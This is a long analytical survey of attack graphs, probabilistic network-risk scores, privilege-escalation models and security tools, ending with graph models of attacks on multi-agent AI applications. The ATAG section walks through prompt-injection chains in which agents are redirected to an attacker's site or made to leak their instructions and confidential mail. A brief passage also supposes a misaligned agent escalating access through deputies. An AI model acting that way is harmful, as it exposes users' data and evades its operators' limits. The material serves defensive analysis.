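The blast radius of a starting point is everything reachable from it. In the grid R, this is the set of hosts with a 1 in that starting point's row, plus the starting point itself. Some tools report only the number of hosts, so the payroll database counts the same as a forgotten test machine.

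A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves no path from the start to the goal. If every route to the contract archive passes through the file server, the step of gaining access to the file server is a cut by itself. If a second route avoids the file server, any cut must also include a step from that route.

*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a NIST report (Singhal and Ou, 2011), gives a numerical example. A company has a web server, a database server and a group of workstations, each with one known flaw. An attacker on the internet can reach the database server through the web server or a workstation. The table gives the estimated chance that the attacker takes over each machine after various changes.

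| Change | Database server | Web server | Workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Repair the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Repair the database server | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Repair the workstations | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Block workstations from the database server | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The last row shows the effect of removing a single edge. The risk to the database server drops by about three quarters, which is a large reduction for one firewall rule. But an attacker who controls a workstation can still try to reach the database server through the web server, so the edge is not a cut. The workstations and whatever their users keep on them are as exposed as before. The attacker can still reach all three kinds of machine, so the blast radius is unchanged.

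Both routes end with the database server's flaw, so repairing that flaw is a cut. The repair protects the database server against the attacks in the graph but doesn't protect the other machines.

The 0.47 is easy to reproduce. Singhal and Ou put the chance of taking over the web server at 0.2. They put the chance that a user visits a malicious website at 0.8, and the chance that the visit then leads to control of the workstation at 0.9, which makes 0.72 for both. The attacker gets within range of the database server either through the web server, or, in the other 80% of cases, through a workstation: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.776. The last step succeeds with a chance of 0.6, and 0.776 × 0.6 is about 0.47. (The same arithmetic suggests that the workstation figure in the second row should be 0.72 and not 0.74, because repairing the web server stops it from infecting visitors.)

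Removing edges also costs money and disrupts legitimate work. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) describes a test network where 13 possible protective measures produced 2¹³ = 8,192 possible plans, and uses a search algorithm to find the plans with the best trade-offs between cost and expected loss. An administrator who cannot afford a complete cut needs a way to compare partial cuts, which is the main reason for attaching probabilities to an attack graph.

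### Probabilities on the steps

In 2008 Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, gave every step e an individual score p(e), the chance that an attacker carries it out once all its preconditions hold. The cumulative score P(e) is the chance that an attacker gets that far and succeeds. If a step needs two conditions, c₁ and c₂, then

P(e) = p(e) × P(c₁) × P(c₂)

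and if either of two steps, e₁ and e₂, is enough to make a condition true, then

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂)

The subtraction avoids double-counting cases where both steps succeed. In the paper's example, an attacker can get an ordinary user's access to a file server through two steps with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, or through one difficult step with a score of 0.1. The first route has a 0.72 chance of success, and the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748. The same method, applied to the rest of the graph, gives a 0.087 chance of full control of the database server.

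Wang and colleagues interpret these numbers as fractions of attackers. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of those who attack the network can and will carry out the step, and an attacker who repeats a step still counts only once. This interpretation is clear but hard to reconcile with the formulas, which assume that the steps are independent. The step with a score of 0.8 occurs three times in the example, against different machines, and presumably the same 80% of attackers have the skill for it each time. Treating every kind of step in the example as a skill that an attacker either has or lacks would reduce the final score from 0.087 to 0.072. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the independence assumption and leave its removal to future work.

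A Bayesian attack graph can represent some of these dependencies. Each node is a statement that is true or false, and a table gives the chance that it is true for every combination of its direct causes. The chance of any complete combination of n statements S₁ to Sₙ is the product of the entries that apply:

Pr(S₁, …, Sₙ) = Pr(S₁ | causes of S₁) × … × Pr(Sₙ | causes of Sₙ)

Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate this with four nodes. D means that a remote attacker is active, with a chance of 0.7. If D is true, the attacker gains foothold B with a chance of 0.85 and foothold C with a chance of 0.7. C always leads to A, control of a file server, whereas B alone does so with a chance of 0.65. The chance of A is then

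0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.65) ≈ 0.61

Combining the separate chances of B and C as if they were independent gives 0.69. That is too high because both need an active attacker, so they fail together when there is none.

Evidence can also change the probabilities in the graph. If the administrator discovers that an attacker controls the file server, the chance that the attacker gained foothold C rises from 0.49 to 1 × 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.81. An investigator could use this to decide where to look first. When there are several pieces of evidence, Poolsappasit and colleagues assume that they are mutually independent, which would be wrong for B and C in their example. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues observed that earlier work had concentrated on building such models rather than analysing them, and proposed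 efficient algorithms for exact calculation.

### Two routes to one goal

A small example shows the effect of shared steps. Two routes lead to a goal, and each has two steps. The first step has a 0.5 chance of success and the second has a 0.4 chance, so each route on its own has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of success.

If the routes are independent, both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.36. Suppose instead that both routes begin with the same step, such as obtaining a particular key. That step succeeds with probability 0.5, and at least one of the two second steps then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The agent now reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32.

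The difference is small with two routes but grows quickly as more are added. With ten independent routes of this kind, the chance is about 0.89. With ten routes that share the first step, it is just under 0.50, and more routes can't raise it above 0.50 because that is the chance of getting the key. The shared step is also a cut, so a defender who protects that key closes every route at once, instead of blocking each one separately as independent routes would require.

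Dependence can also push the chance up. The 0.2 for a single route assumes that success at the second step is independent of success at the first. If one skill or one credential serves for both, the chance could be as high as 0.4. Multiplying along a route can therefore make a long route look safer than it is, while treating overlapping routes as separate overstates the danger to the network. Which error is larger depends on what the steps have in common. An AI agent's steps share at least the model, which attempts each one with the same abilities and habits.

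### A measure of lateral movement

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) apply this kind of arithmetic to whole networks in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*. Both work for ColorTokens, a security vendor that promotes dividing networks into small, isolated segments, and they present their measure as a way to evaluate such divisions.

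They start from a sensible observation. An intruder with a valid account can log in to another machine without exploiting any flaw, so repairing flaws does not stop this kind of movement. They therefore attach a "pivot potential" to each type of service, the assumed chance that an attacker can use it to move on. Remote login gets a high value, 0.9 in their examples, and a database connection gets 0.2. Reachable services form the grid A, and the pivot potentials form a second grid, W. P₁ contains a 1 for every direct connection and for every machine's access to itself. Each further hop updates the grid:

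Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∨ (Pₖ ⊗ W)

Here ⊗ multiplies the chances along each route, and both operators combine alternative routes as if they were independent. Two figures come from the final grid. Lateral-movement susceptibility is the average chance of getting from one machine to another, and the blast-radius estimate is the average share of the network an attacker takes over, including the starting machine. For a made-up network of three machines and two hops, the figures are 0.55 and 70%.

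The evidence for the measure is thin. The abstract refers to "anonymized enterprise snapshots", but the paper works through only two invented networks and adds an observation from one real company, which Tyagi and Murugesan call qualitative and not a statistical study. The pivot potentials are assumptions. Tyagi and Murugesan concede that routes may not be independent when an attack uses a single stolen credential, and suggest counting only the most likely route as a lower bound. That exception covers much of the lateral movement they set out to measure.

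The paper's arithmetic also has problems. In the three-machine example, it attributes the large blast radius to a connection with a pivot potential of 0.9. But its method treats every first hop as certain, so setting that 0.9 to zero would not change the two-hop result. In the second example, the paper gives a two-hop route a chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but its own rule gives 0.2.

The formula has a more serious fault after the second hop. The three-machine network has one simple route from the web server to the database, and the two-hop calculation gives it a chance of 0.3. A third round raises this to 0.51, although three hops open no new route, because the formula counts the same last step again as an independent chance. With more rounds the figure approaches 1. These results exceed the upper bound of 0.3 that the paper claims to prove. The paper does not present the increase as a model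 of an attacker who keeps trying, though it could be read as a crude one. The underlying idea, that a remote login usually gives an intruder more than a database connection does, remains reasonable without the formula.

Even a corrected version would need adapting for agents. Averaging over all starting machines makes sense for an intruder who might land anywhere, but a company knows where its agent starts, so only the row for the agent's own server is relevant.

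### Where the numbers come from

Most of the probabilities in this literature come from expert judgement. Wang and colleagues suggest deriving probabilities from scores in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. A fixed formula calculates these scores from experts' assessments, such as how complicated an attack is, rather than from counts of how often attackers succeed.

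The conversion is also a matter of judgment. Singhal and Ou translate high, medium and low complexity into chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply three components of the score, which amounts to dividing the CVSS "exploitability" rating by ten. The flaw in Singhal and Ou's web server has high complexity and an exploitability rating of 4.9, so its chance is 0.2 under the first method and 0.49 under the second.

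The weights for steps that depend on people have even less evidence behind them. Singhal and Ou use 0.8 for the chance that a user visits a malicious website, but whoever runs the tool has to supply that number, and they suggest asking administrators multiple-choice questions about how likely such a visit is. Poolsappasit and colleagues describe the chance that an attacker is active as the administrator's "subjective belief". An agent that finds a key and uses it exploits no software flaw, so CVSS has no score for that step. It is also hard to interpret a weight as a fraction of attackers when the possible attacker is one model that the company has installed, perhaps in many copies that can each try again.

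Such numbers can still help with comparisons. If the web server's chance of compromise in Singhal and Ou's example is 0.49 instead of 0.2, and nothing else changes, blocking the workstations from the database server still reduces the risk to the database more than repairing the web server does. But the risk that remains after that block rises from 0.12 to 0.29.

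## Privilege escalation: how access rights lead to further rights

Some permissions let their holder change other permissions. The owner of a file can let colleagues read it, and an administrator can create new accounts. A series of permitted actions can therefore give a program rights that nobody meant it to have, even if it exploits no software flaw. Whether a program can gain a particular right is still a question of reachability, but each step can now change which later steps are possible.

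### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes how access rights can lead to further rights. It describes the state of a permission system as (S, O, P). S is the set of subjects, the users and running programs that can act. O is the set of objects, which includes files and the subjects themselves. P is the access matrix, a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell P[s, o] lists the rights that s has over o.

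The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example:

```
give_read(Owner, Other, File):
    if P[Owner, File] contains "own"
    then add "read" to P[Other, File]
```

Suppose a clerk owns a contract file and uses a command to let the procurement agent read it. The agent cannot pass the right on, because only the file's owner can use that command. If the administrators later add a command that lets any reader share a file with a colleague, the right can spread from the agent to everyone.

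A state is unsafe for a right r if some sequence of commands can put r into a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. Nearly every useful system is therefore unsafe, because owners can give others access. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects, such as the owner, from the matrix before testing for safety. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, explain why this is a mistake. A leak can pass through a trusted administrator who would never start one, so the analysis should leave trusted subjects in the matrix but forbid them to act.

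### Why no general algorithm exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every permission system. They did this by showing that a permission system can simulate any computer.

The computer is a Turing machine, a mathematical model with a strip of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. It sets what the machine writes there, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state.

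The proof represents each cell of the strip as a subject. Every subject owns the next one, which records the order of the cells. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and the subject under the head has one more right for the machine's state. The matrix below represents a strip with the symbols W, X, Y and Z, where the machine is in state q and its head is on the second cell.

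| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q on symbol X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The matching command checks for q and X in the same cell, replaces both with Y and adds p to the cell of s₁. If the head moves right past the last cell, another command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at a time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step, and the right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

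The problem is undecidable only if the system can create new subjects. Otherwise the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents, so a program could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this version of the problem is decidable but probably takes exponential time. With twenty subjects and three kinds of right, the matrix has 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 yes-or-no entries, which gives 2¹²⁰⁰ possible matrices.

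Monotonicity helps less here than it did with attack graphs. In a second paper in 1978, Harrison and Ruzzo studied systems that never delete anything, and safety is still undecidable for them, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. MulVAL's procedure finishes quickly because it works through a fixed list of possible conditions, but the list has no end if commands can create new subjects.

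The 1976 paper also shows that an algorithm can decide safety for systems in which each command makes only one change. Such systems are unrealistic, because one command cannot both create a file and record who owns it. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is, which wrongly assumed that such systems are monotonic for the purpose of safety analysis.

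### Take and grant

Researchers responded to the negative result by studying particular lists of commands. The best-known is the take-grant model. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presents a fast test for this model, and *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) restates and extends the results.

The model is a graph whose nodes are subjects and passive objects, and whose edges carry rights. It has four rules, and only subjects can use them:

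- **Take:** if x has the right "take" over y, x can copy any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up its own rights over y.

Suppose the procurement agent has only the grant right over a clerk's account, and the clerk can read the contract archive. Rights seem to flow in one direction, from the agent to the clerk. But if both cooperate, they can also flow back:

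1. The agent creates a folder, over which it has both take and grant rights.
2. The agent gives the clerk the grant right over the folder.
3. The clerk grants the folder the right to read the archive.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

The direction of the edges therefore does not matter between cooperating subjects. In a graph that contains only subjects, p can obtain a right over q exactly when a subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant edges, pointing either way, connects p to that subject. Passive objects cannot act, so a route can cross them only where the edges form certain patterns, such as a chain of take edges that all point the same way.

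A program can check these conditions in linear time, which means time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Although the create rule lets the graph grow without limit, the program only has to examine the initial graph and never has to try out sequences of commands.

The test assumes that everyone cooperates, even against their own interests. Snyder also defines theft, in which the existing holders never hand over the right themselves. A subject can steal a right exactly when it can obtain the take right over a holder. The holder may still help unwittingly, for example after being tricked into granting a different right. Snyder uses the term "conspiracy" for the number of subjects who have to act, and gives a way to calculate the smallest number that would work. This number may be more useful for assessing an AI agent than a yes or no, since a route the agent can complete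 alone is more worrying than one that needs help from five employees.

### What this means for real systems

The two results are consistent because undecidability applies to a language in which an administrator can write any list of commands, while the fast test applies to one list of four rules. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into their theorem, since it can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe or to find an algorithm for a whole class of systems.

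Safety, the question of whether a user could ever gain a particular access right, can be decided in some systems where owners control who may use their files, as they do on most ordinary computers. Li and Tripunitara call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable in all such systems. For the Graham-Denning scheme, a classic example, they give an algorithm that decides safety in time that grows with the cube of the input size. Several later schemes are special cases or simple extensions of Graham-Denning. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a thesis, concludes that the take-grant model can also reveal security flaws in existing systems once it has the right extensions.

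Cloud permissions are a harder case because they involve many more kinds of rules. In *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, Shevrin and Margalit (2023) build a finite model of Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system that decides who may do what. They use a model checker to search for sequences of permitted actions that change the policies and end at a target, such as a classified file, whereas Zelkova, AWS's own tool, checks the policies as they currently stand. In their example, a policy explicitly forbids an administrator's account from changing its own permissions, but a sequence of five permitted actions still leads from that account to the classified data.

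The model leaves out details that do not affect the answer, which keeps it small. For example, if an attacker can rewrite a policy, the model treats the new policy as allowing everything, so it does not have to include every version the attacker might write. The tool took less than a minute to find attacks of up to five steps in accounts with hundreds of resources.

Shevrin and Margalit could not assume monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses a permission once gained. AWS permits an action only if at least one policy statement allows it and none denies it. A new policy can contain both kinds of statement, so an attacker can lose one permission while gaining another, and may have to give up a permission before getting further. An analysis that assumes monotonicity can miss such routes.

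The model contains only the ways of gaining privileges that researchers had described when Shevrin and Margalit built it. It also leaves out firewalls and other network restrictions, so it may report routes that the network would block. Network reachability tools do cover these connections, but they don't show who could change the permissions.

### Paths through identities

Most companies have permissions that nobody has reviewed as a whole. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), who worked at Microsoft, studied the consequences in one large organization. Using data from eight and a half days in March 2007, they built a graph of 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are named sets of accounts that share permissions. An edge from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second or act with its rights.

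| Edge | Reason for the edge | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine → account | The account logged in to the machine | 130,796 |
| Account → machine | The account has administrative rights there | 309,182 |
| Group → machine | The group has administrative rights there | 380,320 |
| Account → group | The account belongs to the group | 3,695,878 |

None of these edges represents a software flaw. The first kind exists because a computer must be able to act for the logged-in user, for example to open files on other machines. Suppose an administrator logs in to the procurement agent's server to install an update. The graph then has an edge from the server to the administrator's account, and edges from that account to every machine the administrator manages. Dunagan and colleagues call an attack that spreads this way an identity snowball.

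The graph leaves out login times and treats every login as one that will happen again, which is pessimistic. The researchers therefore also tried the opposite assumption, that an attacker can use a login only at the moment it happens and that it never recurs. They started from 100 random machines, and in the median case the attacker could still control over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

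The Heat-ray system looks for a small number of edges whose removal would split the attack graph into large separate pieces. An ordinary cut protects one chosen goal, but a company also has reason to stop an attacker from taking over thousands of unimportant desktops. Heat-ray proposes changes to an administrator, who accepts or rejects them, and uses the answers to estimate which others would be acceptable. It made 9,000 proposals in ten rounds, which took less than three hours. The researchers judged 1,745 of them practical, using guidelines they had developed with the organization's administrators, though the paper's breakdown by type adds up to 2,217.

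To measure the effect, they drew random samples of 1,000 machines and counted how many would give an attacker a route to more than 1,000 others.

| Changes to the graph | Machines with a route to over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Heat-ray, first round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Remove administrative rights from 167 large or powerful groups | 503 |
| Restrict each powerful account to one machine | 776 |
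| Both of these simple rules | 240 |

The paper's main result is a 96% reduction, from 981 to 41. The first round cut the number by more than half with only 78 changes. Groups with thousands of members had been given administrative rights on some machines, presumably because that was easier than deciding who needed them. An AI agent that joins such a group for convenience also acquires these rights.

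The figures count possible attack routes rather than actual attacks. They come from one organization, and the samples include only machines that somebody logged in to during the period. The comparison with the simple rules is more convincing, because each rule could make as many proposals as Heat-ray and still left far more machines exposed. Rules that look at one group or account at a time miss how groups and accounts combine. Dunagan and colleagues acknowledge that even Heat-ray could not bring the number of exposed machines to zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

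Companies now sell this kind of analysis as attack path management. Their software maps the identities in a network and looks for points that many routes share, repeating the process because a single login or new group member can add a route. SpecterOps (2025), one of the vendors, says the aim is to understand why attack paths exist as well as to close them, and that programmes almost always concentrate on restricting access to the most highly privileged identities. That priority makes sense for most intruders, but for an AI agent, the company would also want to examine routes that start from the agent's own account, even if that account has few access rights.

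### The confused deputy

An account can also affect a resource without ever obtaining a right to it. The standard example, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file they named. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file of its own, so the operators had given it permission to write in that file's directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

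According to Hardy, the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who had given it access to the directory, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the operators gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose.

Patching the compiler would not have been easy. It could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to ask for that, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the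 billing records. Hardy was not neutral, since he worked for a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, but his explanation of the problem does not depend on capabilities being the right solution.

In the Tymshare case, the customer's row in an access matrix stayed the same, so a safety analysis that looked only for new rights would have found the billing file safe. Harrison and colleagues could represent such cases by modelling indirect reading as a command that gives a subject the right to read a file and immediately takes it away. Their definition counts even this brief appearance of the right as a leak. But somebody has to know that a service acts for its callers in this way, and write the command. The contract archive's export function, which emails contracts under the archive's own account, is such a service.

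The same problem arises whenever people delegate work to AI agents. The procurement agent has its own access to the financial systems and takes requests from employees who have less access. If an employee asks it to compare all supplier prices, it may draw on contracts the employee is not allowed to see. Instructions can also reach the agent through prompt injection, for example in an email from a vendor. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by a security vendor, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and proposes capabilities as the remedy.

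Capabilities would probably help less with an AI agent than they would have with the compiler at Tymshare. The compiler's programmers knew what each write operation was for and could have attached the right capability to it. A language model chooses its actions based on a mixture of requests and other text, and if it has two capabilities, it may use the wrong one. An operator can still limit the damage by giving the agent only the capabilities that the current task needs.

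A misaligned agent can also make the requests itself, with the archive, the mail system and other agents as possible deputies.

### Following actual logins

Unlike Heat-ray's graph of possible routes, a graph of recorded logins shows the routes people actually took, and a defender can search it for signs of an intrusion. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) searched such a graph, using 15 months of records from the corporate network of Dropbox, an online storage company. The records covered about 784 million logins between 2,327 machines, and about 3.5 million remained after the researchers filtered out those that gave no meaningful access to the other machine.

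Ordinary anomaly detectors look for unusual logins, but these are common in large companies because people return from holiday, change teams, or repair machines they rarely use. Hopper instead links logins into paths, tries to infer who started each path, and looks for paths where that person both switched to someone else's credentials and reached a machine they could not otherwise access. Ho and colleagues reason that intruders move through a network to get at something their first victim could not reach, so they need somebody else's credentials.

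Login records do not always show who started a path of logins. If two people have recently logged in to a server and someone then logs in from it to another machine, either could be responsible. Hopper applies simple rules to the clear cases and ranks the unclear ones by how unusual they are.

The data contained no known real intrusion, so Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on 326 simulated attacks and one exercise by Dropbox's red team, professionals who attack their own company to test it. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), including the red team's. It missed nine because the records about some machines were wrong, and would have caught the other nine if the researchers had allowed it more alarms per day.

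At the chosen setting, the detector raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. The best earlier detector raised nearly eight times as many to find the same number of attacks. A security team could manage nine a day, but for over a year every alarm it investigated would have been false, except those from the one exercise. The detection rate is less certain, because the researchers' own program generated almost all of the attacks and moved through the network the way they assumed intruders would.

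Legitimate work sometimes breaks the assumption about credentials. About two in five of the 2,216 false alarms from clear cases came from administrators using their own, more powerful credentials to set up laptops for new owners.

Ho and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who log in by hand, and exclude malware that spreads between machines by itself. An AI agent fits neither description very well, because it may choose each step much as a person would, but at the speed of a program. The assumption about credentials covers an intruder who starts with a weak account and wants a stronger one. It would also cover an agent that picks up a key nobody meant it to have, but not one that does harm with the rights the company gave it.

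## Attack graphs built for AI agent applications

The attack graphs described so far represent an AI agent, if at all, as a program running on a host under some account. They cannot express that one agent passes its output to another, or that a stranger's email can change what an agent does. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adds both to MulVAL, which builds attack graphs from facts and rules. ATAG is meant for applications in which several agents divide a job.

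### What ATAG adds to MulVAL

The analyst first describes the application as a list of facts.

| Subject | What the facts record |
|---|---|
| Agents | Which agent takes the user's request, which one delivers the result, and whether the result is text or an action |
| Tools | Which tools each agent can use |
| Direct communication | Which agent passes data to which, and whether the data goes through short-term memory, long-term memory or straight from output to input |
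| Indirect communication | Which agents exchange data through a shared resource |
| Outside contacts | Which agents exchange data with websites, mail servers and other internet services |
| Weaknesses | Which language model each agent runs on, which known attacks work on that model, and which protective filters the agent lacks |

Rules then determine how an attack can spread from one agent to the next. With the names simplified, one of them looks like this:

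```
actsBeyondItsRole(AgentB) :-
    openToPromptInjection(AgentA),
    passesDataTo(AgentA, AgentB),
    runsOn(AgentB, Model),
    hasKnownWeakness(Model),
    exchangesDataWithInternet(AgentB).
```

If an outsider can plant instructions in agent A's input and A passes data to agent B, B may also act outside its job, provided that B is connected to the internet and its model has a suitable weakness.

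The nine rules that Gandhi and colleagues print do not use all the detail in the facts. None of them refers to the facts about tools or distinguishes one kind of memory from another. The rules therefore treat an instruction planted in long-term memory, which could still be there the next day, like one that disappears when the task ends. Neither of the two worked examples includes a host, an account or a credential, so they do not show how an attack on the agents could continue into the rest of a company's network.

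### A database of weaknesses, and a risk score

MulVAL gets its facts about software flaws from a public database. No equivalent existed for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Each record describes one attack on one version of a model and lists the kind of tool involved, the tool's permissions, the severity and, if known, the success rate. One recorded attack, which plants a malicious file among the documents a model consults, worked 64% of the time against a small version of Llama 3.

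The database had 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own experiments. That is little more than one attack per model, so a model without a record has probably not been examined. The comparison with software flaws is also loose, because a program either contains a flaw or does not, while an attack on a language model works some fraction of the time with the particular wording tried.

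ATAG uses these success rates to calculate two kinds of risk score. An agent's score is the number of its connections to other agents multiplied by the success rate of the attack. The number of connections is meant as a proxy for the damage the agent could do, but it is a poor one. In the email application described below, the agent that sorts incoming mail has four connections in the facts, while the agent that can send mail to strangers has only three.

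ATAG scores a path by multiplying the scores of everything each step requires. If several steps lead to the same conclusion, it uses the highest score, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula for ordinary attack graphs also counts the alternatives. Multiplying treats the steps as independent, although every agent in both worked examples runs on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Gandhi and colleagues give no scores for either example, so it is hard to judge whether the ranking would be useful.

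### The trip planner and the email responder

The first example is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. One extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, the next searches the web, and the last writes an itinerary. An attacker inserts an instruction into the request to send the second agent to a website the attacker controls. Hidden text on the site recommends a "restaurant" at a location the attacker has chosen, and the itinerary directs the traveller there.

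ATAG's graph for this attack has 18 nodes: twelve facts, three steps and three conclusions. They form a single chain in which the first agent is open to prompt injection, the second acts beyond its role, and the third gives the user false information. The first step requires the first agent to have no input filter, so adding one would break the chain, but only because ATAG models filters as perfect. The rules also include no path that starts with the second agent finding a malicious website during an ordinary search.

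The email responder has five agents. A coordinator hands out work, and the others fetch mail, sort it, rank it by urgency, and write and send replies. The attacker's first email gets the sorting agent to reveal its instructions, which the reply agent then mails back. The attacker uses this information to write a second email that gets the reply agent to search the inbox for confidential messages and send some of their contents. ATAG's graph contains six conclusions about the agents, covering all but the one that ranks mail.

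The rules closely follow the attack as the researchers carried it out, so the rule for data theft requires that the reply agent has already leaked instructions. But an attacker who correctly guessed how the application worked might not need the first email. The whole graph also depends on the coordinator being vulnerable to prompt injection, even though the attacker's text arrives in mail that another agent fetches. If a company filtered only the user's requests to the coordinator, the attack would disappear from the graph but could still work.

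Gandhi and colleagues wrote ATAG's rules to describe the attacks in their examples, so their conclusion that it "successfully captured all demonstrated vulnerabilities and attack paths" is true but doesn't show that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of. The examples do show that MulVAL's language can express attacks that pass from agent to agent, and that such attacks are possible in applications of this type. The researchers didn't measure how many real routes ATAG misses, how many of its routes would fail in practice, or how well it works on larger applications, which they left to future work. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026), the version published a year later, covers three applications instead of two.

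### Three later models

Three papers from 2026 also use graphs to study what agents can do, but for different purposes. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present SEAGENT, which blocks forbidden actions while agents are working. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to check how a company has distributed permissions among its agents. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) look for dangerous combinations of skills, which are packages of instructions and programs that users install to give an agent new abilities.

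| | Ji and colleagues | Parisel | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Users, agents, tool calls and databases | Agents | Skills, with their inputs, outputs and effects |
| Edges | Information has passed from one to the other during the current task | One agent can influence another, and their permissions lie far apart in the company | The agent could pass one skill's output to the other skill |
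| Question | Would this action complete a forbidden flow of information? | Could agents together exercise powers the company wants to keep apart? | Which skills are dangerous to install together? |
| Evaluation | No attack succeeded in two benchmarks | One invented example | 612 dangerous chains, of which 79.2% worked on average |
| Attacker | Someone who manipulates what the agents read, or an untrusted agent from a third party | Agents that cooperate, that someone has compromised, or that the company has coordinated badly | An outsider who plants content where a skill will read it |

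### Escalation as doing more than the task needs

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly than is usual. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request q. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action τ with

τ ∉ T_q

The agent may already have had permission to take that action. Under this definition, a procurement agent that reads one more contract than it needs has escalated its privileges, even if nobody would object.

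Ji and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, nobody can list T_q in advance for every request, so SEAGENT relies on labels and general rules. Each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output comes from a verified source. Agents and databases have similar labels. SEAGENT adds an edge to its graph whenever an agent calls a tool, receives data or sends a message. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden patterns. One is a chain from unverified outside information to a tool that can change something important. Another is a chain from an untrusted agent, through any number of other agents, to a sensitive tool, which covers the confused deputy. If no pattern matches, SEAGENT allows the call.

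SEAGENT's graph contains only what has already happened and the action the agent is about to take, whereas an attack graph contains everything that could happen. SEAGENT can therefore stop an action nobody foresaw if it matches a forbidden pattern, but it cannot show an administrator in advance which systems an agent could reach.

In AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. This result is not very surprising, because the attacks use outside information to reach a sensitive tool, which the first pattern forbids. SEAGENT's success depends mainly on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The only evidence on untrusted agents and confused deputies is one worked example.

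SEAGENT had a mixed effect on ordinary work. In one benchmark, it wrongly blocked only two tasks, both requiring three or more tools. In another version of the test, with SEAGENT's memory component switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, and from 74% to 50% for tasks that needed two tools.

### Least autonomy

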